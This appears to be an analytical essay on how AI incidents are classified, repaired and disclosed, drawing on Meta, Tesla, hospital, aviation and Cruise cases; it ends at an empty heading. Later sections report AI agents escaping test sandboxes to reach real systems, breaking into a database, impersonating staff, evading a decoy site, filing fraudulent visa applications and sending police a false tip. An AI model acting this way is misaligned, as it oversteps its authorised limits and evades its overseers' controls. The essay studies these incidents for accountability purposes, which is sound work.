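Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters investigation, describes a document of more than 200 pages on what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, which allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies"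 and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

If Meta is right, someone made a drafting mistake that the reviewers missed, and the incident would be an unmitigated risk. Approval of a 200-page document doesn't prove that anyone read every example in it. But the document was a set of instructions, and a chatbot that flirted with a child was doing something those instructions allowed.

The staff messages also make a drafting mistake less plausible. According to DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report on the court filing, Meta's head of child safety policy objected in January 2024 to letting adults create romantic characters under 18. In March 2024, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the team's leaders had refused and called it Mark Zuckerberg's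 decision. US Senator Edward Markey had also written to Meta in 2023 to warn about the risks of chatbots to minors.

Meta says that the state picked its documents selectively. The filing contains no messages by Zuckerberg, and other messages describe him as wanting to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers. On this evidence, Meta probably chose deliberately to allow romantic chatbots for teenagers, but it is unproven that any senior manager knowingly accepted the passages about young children. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). That verdict concerned the general safety of Instagram and Facebook, so it doesn't settle how to classify the chatbot rules.

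Deleting the passages was a small repair, and Meta left other passages that Reuters had questioned unchanged. The larger repairs came later:

- In October 2025 Meta announced parental controls, including a way to turn off private chats with AI characters, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- In January 2026 it said it would withdraw the characters from teenagers altogether until a new version was ready. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* notes that teenagers could still use the main Meta AI assistant. The new characters would keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies, according to Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*.
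- In July 2026 it announced alerts for parents whose children's chats suggest a risk of suicide (ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026)).
- In October 2026 it let parents see the topics of their children's chats in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*.

Meta announced the off switch about 19 months after its employees had written about asking for one. By then the company was under heavy outside pressure, which may explain the change better than the class of the incident does. But a regulator choosing a repair in 2024 would have found the messages very useful, because they named a specific precaution the company could have taken. The regulator would have learned from the label "deliberate deployment choice" only that somebody had refused a precaution.

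### A software fix for a design choice

Tesla's Autopilot recall is a good test of whether a patch can repair a deliberate design. Autopilot's steering feature, Autosteer, keeps a car in its lane, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla designed it mainly for motorways but let drivers switch it on elsewhere.

The hazard was known by 2017, when the National Transportation Safety Board, after a fatal crash in Florida, recommended that carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention.

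In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. The recall notice said that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla disagreed with the analysis by the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, but agreed to send the cars a software update. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

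NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" had apparently played a role. At the same time, it opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing crashes in updated cars and its own early tests. It also noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and let drivers easily reverse it.

NHTSA soon counted 20 crashes in updated cars. That count alone doesn't show that the update failed, since some crashes are expected among two million cars and the rate before and after matters more. The update's design is better evidence. The cars still allowed Autosteer on roads it wasn't meant for and relied on warnings to get drivers to use it properly. Tesla could have used the same update to prevent Autosteer from switching on there, so a patch can repair a design choice if it changes the choice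 itself.

### Strong and weak repairs

Hospitals can describe this difference with a ranking from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which orders repairs by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The National Patient Safety Foundation adopted the ranking in its 2015 guidelines. A reminder to check a tube before connecting it is weak, whereas a connector that won't fit the wrong tube is strong because it works even when a tired nurse forgets to check.

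Here is how the hierarchy works in hospitals, with a rough placement of the AI companies' repairs.

| Strength | Hospital repairs | Repairs by AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Redesigned equipment or rooms; devices that prevent an error; simpler processes | Anthropic's replacement of the faulty shortcut; Meta's withdrawal of AI characters from teenagers |
| Intermediate | Checklists; more staff; software changes; fewer distractions | Anthropic's automatic tests for stray characters; Tesla's suspension of inattentive drivers |
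| Weaker | Warnings; double checks; training; new policies | Tesla's more prominent alerts; Meta's deletion of passages; OpenAI's resolution to value testers' impressions more |

A promise can move up the table if a company builds it into its systems. OpenAI's rule that behaviour problems can block a launch is a policy, which a manager in a hurry can overrule. It would be much stronger if the release software blocked the launch until the testers had signed off. In the online pharmacy case with the unread warning, software that blocked every release with an open safety warning would be a strong repair, whereas telling testers to follow up would be weak.

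Hospital investigations seldom produce strong repairs. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert et al., 2018) examined 227 root-cause analyses from the Australian state of Victoria. Of their 1,137 recommendations, 8% were strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. In 72% of the analyses, investigators made no strong recommendations.

Kellogg and colleagues (2017) found a similar preference in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, which reviewed 302 analyses from eight years at an American hospital. Training was the most common kind of solution, at 20%, followed by changes to a process and reinforcement of existing policy. Several types of event kept happening even though the hospital had repeatedly investigated them.

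Weak repairs are cheap, quick and within the investigating team's authority. A ward manager can arrange a training session but usually can't replace every infusion pump in the hospital. Engineers at an AI company are in a similar position when the best repair would be to delay a profitable product.

The ranking should be treated with some caution because it rests more on engineering experience with human error than on trials that compare repairs. The repeated events in Kellogg's study don't prove that stronger measures would have prevented them. A strong repair also doesn't help if it addresses the wrong problem. Even a perfect filter for brand names, for example, would not fix the pharmacy's dead queue.

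### Evidence for the two claims

The evidence that an incident's class predicts which repair a company chooses is weak. In the cases above, class made little difference to the immediate repair. The later repairs fit the classes better, with improved detection at Anthropic, a new launch rule at OpenAI and a withdrawn product at Meta. But the harms were also very different. Worse answers to programming questions wasted users' time and money, while Meta was facing a lawsuit over the sexual exploitation of children. Severity alone could explain Meta's more drastic repair.

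Anthropic's three changes in 2026 avoid most of that problem, and their lasting repairs followed the type of change more closely than the incident's class. A bug in the code led to better code review, and a bad instruction led to better tests of instructions. The hospital studies give another reason to doubt that class changes the repair. If investigators recommend training and new policies after most incidents, repairs vary too little for class to predict much.

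Researchers could test this on a larger scale with little effort, because Popchanovska and colleagues have published their data, which include articles from the AI Incident Database. They could select a few hundred incidents with good evidence of what the company knew, classify the contributing factors, and compare the repairs while allowing for the severity of the harm. The existing labels for intent wouldn't be good enough, because they mix fraudsters' intentions with developers' decisions.

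There is no direct evidence that recording an incident's class improves the repair, because the main databases and reporting rules have no field for it. The Tesla case shows that a record alone may not be enough. The recall notice identified the weakness in Autosteer's controls, but within five months the regulator doubted the remedy. Nobody can say whether Tesla would have offered a weaker remedy without that notice.

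If a label does help, it will probably help outsiders most, because a company's own engineers can look up earlier warnings in their files. A regulator who knew about the pharmacy's unread warning could refuse to accept a longer list of drug names as the whole repair. A short account of the warning would help the regulator at least as much as a label.

An experiment could separate the effect of the label from the effect of the facts. Researchers would give safety engineers the same set of incidents in three versions: a technical description alone, the description with a class label, and the description with an account of who knew what and when. Other experts would then judge whether the proposed repairs were strong and addressed the right problem, without knowing which version each engineer had read. If adding the account led to better repairs but adding the label did not, incident forms should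 record dates and decisions and leave out the class.

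## Whether blame reduces disclosure

Advocates of keeping fault out of incident reports predict that people will stop reporting if they expect blame. Evidence from aviation and hospitals mostly supports this for individual employees. There is less evidence about companies, and some of it suggests that they report more when they fear getting caught.

All of these studies face the same problem of measurement:

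reports = incidents × share reported

When nurses report more drug errors, their ward may have become more dangerous or much safer. Suppose they report 20 errors one year and 40 the next, and that the first 20 were 10% of the 200 errors they made that year. The 40 reports could then mean 400 errors reported at the same rate, 200 errors reported twice as often, or 100 errors reported four times as often.

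Counts of AI incidents are just as ambiguous. The OECD's count rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). AI systems may have done more harm in those months, or journalists may have written about it more.

### Denmark's changes of rule

Denmark changed its rules for aviation reports twice within a few years, in opposite directions. Christensen (2007), a director of the Danish aviation regulator, recounts in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that in 1997 the freedom of information act forced the regulator to reveal what was in its incident reports. Airlines objected, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the regulator extra information. In 1998 the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996. Parliament had introduced no new punishment, so the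 loss of confidentiality alone was probably enough to deter people from reporting.

By 2000 the regulator, the air traffic service and the professional bodies were worried that aircraft were coming too close together without anybody reporting it, because the people responsible feared sanctions. Parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the new system:

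- Pilots, controllers and mechanics must report certain events, and can be fined if they don't.
- Anyone who reports an event within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline for it, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence.
- Investigators must keep the reporter's identity secret, and breaking this rule is itself an offence.

Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists. ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented at a conference, says reports about flight operations rose by more than 75%. The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002. About 24% of them, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic control, which is close to the working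 group's figure.

Nearly all of the rise in Danish controllers' reports must reflect a greater willingness to report, because the controllers can't have become 60 times more careless in a year. The rise in flight reports is harder to interpret, but it is also too large and sudden for worse flying to explain.

It is less clear which part of the law increased reporting. Parliament made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment at the same time, and the regulator introduced a new form for air traffic incidents and lists of what to report. Perhaps controllers would have reported almost as much if the law had only fined them for not reporting. The fall in 1998 suggests that confidentiality mattered, but neither case had a comparison group, and the figures come from organisations that wanted the new system to succeed.

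The law also gave controllers a reason to report before somebody else did. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only if he or she has reported it too. When an AI developer's model misbehaves in a private test, no outsider is there to report it.

In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew had to abandon a take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because a Boeing 747 was crossing the runway under tow. Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers, and a court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon reported in *Flight International* that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, attributed a 50% fall in controllers' reports to the case. Eurocontrol was campaigning for legal protection for controllers at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise the figure. Still, a finding of fault without a penalty is similar to a foreseeability label, and it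 seems to have frightened controllers.

Danish air traffic controllers reported far more incidents under a law that did not protect gross negligence, so the exclusion apparently didn't deter them much. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to protect honest AI developers but not reckless ones. However, SKYbrary notes that gross negligence is extremely rare in aviation incidents, so few controllers had to wonder whether the exclusion applied to them. Many AI companies would have to wonder, because they often make deliberate deployment choices.

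### Michigan's policy of admitting errors

In the early 2000s the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors, apologising, and offering compensation when poor care had caused an injury. When the hospitals thought the care had been reasonable, they explained why and defended it in court if necessary.

Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared the years before and after the change. The rate of new compensation claims fell by about a third and the rate of lawsuits by about two thirds. The hospitals also resolved claims faster and at lower cost. But the policy may not explain all of the improvement, because the study covered a single hospital system with no control group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period.

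The study measured lawsuits, so it doesn't show whether doctors disclosed more errors. It is relevant because fear of lawsuits is the usual reason for staying silent, and in Michigan admitting errors didn't cause a large increase in lawsuits. The hospitals also had to judge whether care had been reasonable before deciding whether to offer money, which is some evidence against the theory that judging fault always destroys candour.

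An AI company might not have the same experience. A surgeon's error usually injures one patient, who already knows that something went wrong and may mainly want an explanation. If the online pharmacy admitted that its filter had missed brand names since March, it might alert hundreds of parents who didn't know the chatbot had given them bad advice.

### More candour or more errors

Amy Edmondson, who studies teamwork, encountered the measurement problem in a study of eight nursing units in two hospitals, published in 1996. Units whose nurses rated their managers and teams higher tended to have more detected drug errors, although she had expected better-led teams to make fewer. The unit with the most detected errors had about ten times as many as the unit with the fewest.

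Edmondson suspected that nurses in the better-led units were simply more open about their mistakes. She had a researcher observe the units and interview staff without knowing the error counts or the survey results. The researcher's ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors. This is good evidence that fear leads staff to hide errors, because the researcher could not have fitted the ranking to the counts.

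Edmondson's well-known study covered only eight units. Nobody knew the true error rates, so some of the open units may actually have made more mistakes, perhaps because their patients needed more drugs. Edmondson also measured leadership and openness in general, not the effect of a rule about blame.

Following one type of incident for several years can also help. In late 2002 the Danish regulator began a campaign against runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission. Private pilots' incursions rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 over the next three years, according to Christensen's figures. The rise in 2003 may well have come from pilots who had just learned what to report. The later fall is more likely to reflect safer runways than a general loss of interest in reporting, because the regulator still received about 3,700 reports a year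 on average.

The operators of an AI incident repository could make the same comparison. If reports of one kind of failure fell after a repair while reports of other kinds stayed steady, the repair probably worked. A drop in all reports in the month after a large lawsuit would probably mean that companies were disclosing less.

### What reporters say about blame

Interviews can't measure how much blame reduces reporting, but they can show what people leave out and why. In one interview study, punishment did more than stop people from reporting.

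Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, spent two years studying an unnamed organisation with 1,400 employees, about 400 of whom directly operated a process in which mistakes could be dangerous. At first, operators had to report incidents to their line managers, who usually told them to be more careful or sent them for more training. About six months into the study, the organisation let operators report confidentially to a safety team of fellow operators instead.

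The number of reports rose after the change. But operators had been quite willing to confess before it, because a quick admission of "human error" meant that their managers didn't have to investigate further and the operators avoided awkward questions. One operator recalled, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place", and added that the manager had encouraged this. The manager had already assumed a single cause, which happened to suit the operators.

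Counting reports can underestimate the damage that blame does, because an organisation could receive a report about every incident and still learn almost nothing. At the pharmacy, a frightened engineer might promptly admit to leaving brand names off the list but never mention the screen that hid the tester's warning.

The operators told the researchers that they reported more mainly because they felt they could now make a difference, not because they had escaped punishment. If that is right, a promise of protection won't achieve much in a company where nobody acts on the reports. However, the evidence comes from one organisation, and the researchers were closely involved with the new safety team and gave no figures for the number of reports.

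Vijayan interviewed 15 people from biomedical laboratories and five from aviation for *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025). Only two of the laboratory workers said their managers encouraged reporting. Twelve worked where people reported only serious incidents, and one had no reporting system.

In one of their stories, a worker took samples of HIV out of a liquid nitrogen tank without wearing goggles, and the vials burst and splashed the worker's eyes. The worker hesitated to tell the supervisor for fear of a scolding, and a colleague had to argue at length before the worker reported the accident and could get medical help.

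But the laboratory workers also mentioned complicated paperwork, and complained that reports led to new rules instead of explanations. Some organisations had a target of zero incidents, which makes every report look like a failure. Removing blame would leave these obstacles in place. One supervisor who encouraged reports said the team took two or three years to stop seeing them as negative.

The comparison with aviation is weak because Vijayan recruited everyone through personal contacts and asked the two groups different questions. The aviation workers also had a good reason to speak well of reporting, since failing to report is illegal in their industry. Bjørn and Grønlykke interviewed 13 European airline captains for a 2025 student thesis and found that the captains liked just culture but that airlines had not yet realised its full potential for reporting.

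Consequences also deter people only if they know about them. In *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, a thesis on how prosecution affects reporting, Houtman (2009) described an imaginary mid-air collision to a young pilot, who said she would honestly tell the police that she hadn't seen the other aircraft. She was appalled to hear that they could arrest her for manslaughter based on that answer. From 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires, Houtman, a former aviation police officer, concluded that people in some fields had become less willing to report as prosecutors used the criminal law more forcefully. Many interviewees had been willing to incriminate themselves at first, and stopped talking openly only after prosecutors became involved.

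None of these researchers assigned protection from blame at random. A regulator could easily do so by introducing a new protection in randomly chosen regions or companies a year before the others. Researchers could then plant the same harmless fault in every company's test system and count how many companies reported it. This would solve the measurement problem, because they would know how many faults there were.

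### From employees to companies

A controller who reports a mistake worries about a licence, a job and perhaps a criminal trial. A company worries about lawsuits, regulators and its share price, and it can ask its lawyers to estimate the cost of each. A company that cared only about money would report an incident if

R + B < q × (S + B)

where R is the cost of making the report, B is the cost of blame for the incident, S is the extra penalty for hiding it, and q is the chance that the truth comes out anyway.

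Suppose that, in the pharmacy example, the father noticed the wrong dose in time and nobody was hurt. As invented figures, a report costs $100,000, the penalty for hiding the incident is $3 million, and the chance of discovery is 10%.

| Cost of blame (B) | Chance of discovery (q) | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 2 | 10% | 2.1 | 0.5 | No |
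| 2 | 80% | 2.1 | 4.0 | Yes |

Blame discourages the pharmacy from reporting its error only because nobody would probably find out otherwise. If the child had gone to hospital, the father would know that something had gone wrong, and he would be much more likely to discover the error. Fear of blame should therefore lead companies to hide near misses more often than serious injuries. A government can respond by reducing the consequences of blame for companies that report, as a safe harbour does, or by making discovery more likely.

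Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Their 2008 study found that plants were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if they had immunity for the violations they reported. Both pressure and protection seem to have encouraged these companies to disclose violations.

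In a 2011 study, Toffel and Short found that companies that had reported their own violations went on to comply better than similar companies, and that regulators inspected them less often. This suggests that the companies weren't reporting just to avoid inspection. But companies chose whether to report, and those that did may already have been planning to improve. Other researchers have found that the reported violations were often minor, such as faulty record keeping, and companies that report these won't necessarily report serious pollution.

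AI companies have less experience of inspectors than chemical plant operators do, so many of them probably think about lawsuits first. Specialists disagree about whether reporting incidents raises or lowers the legal risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Bloomberg Government that reporting could open the way to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, replied that reporting reduces the risk, because a company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and a record of learning from incidents helps it do so.

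Both views may be right about different incidents. A company with a true malfunction gains from a record of careful testing, but one that ignored a warning for months gains much less, because an honest report would show the other side that it had ignored the warning.

A voluntary repository would therefore over-represent malfunctions relative to neglect, even if every report in it were true. Anyone who used it to estimate how often developers are careless would get a number that is too low.

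Employees and their company may also disagree about disclosure. An engineer who wants to report an incident may fear the company more than the regulator, so protection for companies may not help them. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, based on a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, recommends barring companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop staff from reporting AI hazards to the authorities. The experts left open whether a disclosure should automatically have regulatory consequences or just be kept on file.

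### Companies' own reporting policies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of AI, looked for companies' own policies on reporting serious incidents. As of November 2025, it had found no published policy in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI made a general promise to report them. The companies may have had internal policies, and laws have since required some reports.

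OpenAI and Anthropic had published a good deal about other people's misuse of their models. OpenAI's regular reports covered propagandists and hackers, and gave the number of accounts it had banned. Anthropic's reports were similar. Such reports bring the company little blame, because they describe how it caught someone else doing harm. The contrast is what one would expect if blame affects disclosure, though there are other explanations. For example, misuse reports also help other companies recognise the same attackers.

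OpenAI told the institute that it had response plans for AI safety incidents, with people on call and the ability to restore an older model quickly. It had used that ability to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update. A company can have such plans without having decided whom to tell about an incident.

### Cruise's incomplete account

Cruise, the driverless-car company, had to report its October 2023 crash in San Francisco, but its first accounts were incomplete. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

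Cruise's early reports to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging. Staff showed officials a video of the crash at meetings but did not describe what the car did after it stopped. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise later agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million, and also paid a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

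A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, among other things. It did not find a plan to deceive regulators. Executives had been preoccupied with correcting news stories that wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the original collision, when a human driver had hit the woman first. They neglected the part of the story for which their own car was responsible.

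Cruise reported the crash quickly but gave the version most favourable to itself. This resembles what Dekker and Laursen found among operators. A rule that checks only whether a company has reported would miss this kind of slanted reporting.

The penalties should make other companies more careful about leaving things out, since hiding the dragging hurt Cruise more than an honest account probably would have. But regulators knew about the crash and could ask for the whole video. If an AI company leaves something out of its account of a private test, there may be no video, and regulators may not know the test took place.

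### Disclosures after the Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents while officials were opening investigations into the first of them. This suggests that blame does not quickly stop companies from disclosing incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Disclosure | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI: its models had escaped a test and reached Hugging Face | |
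| 30 July | Anthropic: its models had broken into three organisations' systems | |
| 4 August | | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve its records |
| 24 August | | Alabama's attorney general announces an investigation |
| September | Anthropic: further findings about the cause | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| By 2 October | | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
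| 9 October | Anthropic: a false police tip and other incidents | White House officials call reporting compulsory |

*15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported that the attorneys general demanded all records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) named the company's chief executive as well as the company. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reported that OpenAI was still revealing more cases of rogue agents when California issued its subpoena.

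So the investigations did not stop disclosure, at least for a few months, but this does not show that they had no effect. Companies may have had more incidents to disclose, or may have started looking for them. OpenAI had little reason to expect that it could keep a break-in at a well-known platform secret. And once one company has disclosed an incident, the next disclosure attracts less attention.

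Anthropic's July disclosure is the best evidence of candour, because the company could easily have stayed silent. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and accessed the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

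The earliest incident dated from April, but nobody had noticed it before Anthropic began the review on 23 July. Anthropic found all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not detected anything and might never have found out if Anthropic had not told them.

The company described its approach to repairs as "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture". It took responsibility for the fixes, but gave an account of the causes that was rather lenient toward its models. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the models' values or goals. The models had been told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

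In September, Anthropic reported two recurring alignment problems. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic considered these cases more serious than similar behaviour it had described before. The company deserves credit for publishing the less comfortable explanation. The change in its explanation is also a reason not to finalise an incident's classification based on a developer's first report, even when the developer is open.

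### Late reporting and late detection

Anthropic got a much worse reception in October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company had asked one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model came across a site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia and sent the police a made-up tip. Police responded that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

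Officials criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). But most of that time passed before the company knew about the tip. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October.

The same disclosure covered the 20 visa applications a model had filed with the State Department. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, called the use of government systems "unauthorized and fraudulent". It demanded that companies report incidents immediately and warned that it would not tolerate delay. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) notes that the statement named no penalties for companies that fail to comply.

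A company could respond to this by checking its logs every day, so that it finds a false tip within hours. It could also respond by searching less, since it can't report what it hasn't found and nobody criticised the companies that found nothing. To discourage companies from searching less, a reporting deadline should start when a company detects an incident, and a separate rule should require it to monitor its agents. Officials could then criticise Anthropic for slow detection, which seems fair, without punishing it for carrying out the search.

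Anthropic also had unusual reasons to be open. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and filed the paperwork later in October. Companies don't want bad news shortly before a share sale, but investors can sue if they later discover that a company hid it. Anthropic's behaviour in those months may not predict what it will do when it isn't preparing a share sale, let alone what a less prominent company would do.

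### Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs

On the same day in November 2026, two smaller organisations published accounts of an incident that involved them both. Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models, had given agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. They tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory Labs redirected them to a copy of the site, they worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the real one.

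Neely (2026) notes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that no regulator required either report. Trajectory Labs described a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Companies usually leave out this kind of organisational detail, and it helps explain why nobody stopped the agents sooner. Epoch AI proposed that testers get informed consent beforehand, monitor their tests and report fully afterwards.

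Neely thinks Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs were both open because each was certain the other would publish. That is a guess about their motives, but it fits the formula, since the chance of discovery was close to 100%. The explanation also makes the case less encouraging, because Trajectory Labs could not have kept its part secret. Epoch AI, as the agents' target, had little blame to fear, and a lawsuit was unlikely because nobody was harmed.

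None of these examples includes the organisations that had the most to lose from disclosure and the best chance of avoiding it. Outsiders can't estimate how many such organisations there are from the incidents that companies chose to reveal. They would need to search developers' records themselves and compare what they found with what the developers had reported.

Inspecting a small sample would not be enough. If inspectors had read a random 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs, they would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six in which Claude broke into real systems. Inspectors would need software to search all the runs and people to read the suspicious ones. Anthropic has discussed giving METR, the independent evaluator, access to all its transcripts. If other developers allowed the same, researchers could begin to measure how much goes unreported.

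## Whether public exposure makes developers fix problems

The evidence on whether public exposure leads developers to fix problems is mixed. News coverage of AI incidents has drawn few useful answers from the companies responsible, but companies often made repairs after researchers or regulators published a specific defect and named the company behind it. Evidence on reporting can't settle the question, because a company can disclose a problem without fixing it or fix it without disclosing it.

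### What companies say after an incident

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka studied all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025 and the 4,743 reports about them. Since 2023, the database's editors had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents as official responses, meaning public statements about an incident from an organisation allegedly responsible for it.

Only five of the 163 were statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Many of the others were reactions from victims, parents or legislators. The rest were answers to questions from a journalist or regulator, and the speakers often blamed somebody else. For example, when an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it.

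The official statements included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist tweets within a day of its launch, and a report on a security robot that ran into a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies could hardly deny what had happened. They promised to learn from it, but didn't say what they had learned or would do differently.

Some companies have since become more forthcoming. OpenAI's account of its flattering update and Anthropic's post-mortem on its three bugs both appeared after the researchers had downloaded their data.

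### Incidents with a known culprit

Richards, Benn and Zilka found no sign of more accountability when the responsible organisation was publicly known. About 4% of incidents in which one known organisation was both developer and deployer had a tagged response, compared with about 15% of those in which both were unknown. The first group made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a tagged response, while the second made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with a tagged response.

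When the developer was unknown, other people responded, so the responses don't show that unknown developers were more accountable. Most of these incidents involved deepfakes, such as the fake nude images of girls that reportedly circulated at a New Jersey high school in 2023. The editors tagged 21 responses to that case, from parents, the school, the police and legislators. People asked for new laws because they couldn't ask an unknown developer to fix the problem.

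The comparison is also less reliable than it looks. A third of the 48 incidents is 16, and 45% would have been about 22, so the difference is only about six incidents. And the editors began tagging responses just as deepfakes were becoming common, so they may have missed more responses to older incidents at well-known companies.

Pressure from someone with power seems to matter more than public knowledge of who was responsible. The researchers found responses to seven incidents in which a company had harmed users of a system it both built and ran. In three of them, legislators had held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data laws. In the other four, the company mostly did little more than acknowledge the problem or temporarily switch off a feature. Detroit's police changed how they used face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

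None of this shows how often companies fix their systems. Almost all of the database's reports come from English-language media, and one frequent contributor told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or they ran out of time. So if a company fixed a system six months later without publicity, the repair would probably never reach the database.

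### Facial analysis, before and after

Someone has to test a product again to see whether it has been fixed. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed people's gender from photographs. All three products made the most errors on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the results to the companies privately in December and published them with the companies' names in February 2018.

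For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original audit had not named. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates among the groups tested.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
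| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within about six months of the private notice. Face++ seems to have said the least about the audit, at least in English, but it closed most of its gap, so its public statements were a poor guide to whether it had fixed the problem.

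Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, from an even worse start. Later events make that explanation less likely. Raji and Buolamwini published Amazon's results in January 2019. That October, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested three products on photographs of 80 celebrities (*Saving Face*, 2020). The accuracy gap in guessing gender was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, but 19.1 for Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited. The photographs were different from those in the earlier audit, so Amazon's gap did not necessarily fall by exactly 30.9 points. Amazon was also under pressure from civil-rights groups. Still, in both audits, the companies that auditors had previously named did much better than those they hadn't.

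The repeat test also provided a check on IBM's own figure. IBM reported that its new version misclassified 3.46% of darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers the software gave with at least 99% confidence.

These results are out of date, since the products have changed a great deal, but they are useful here as evidence about how companies respond to publicity.

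### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

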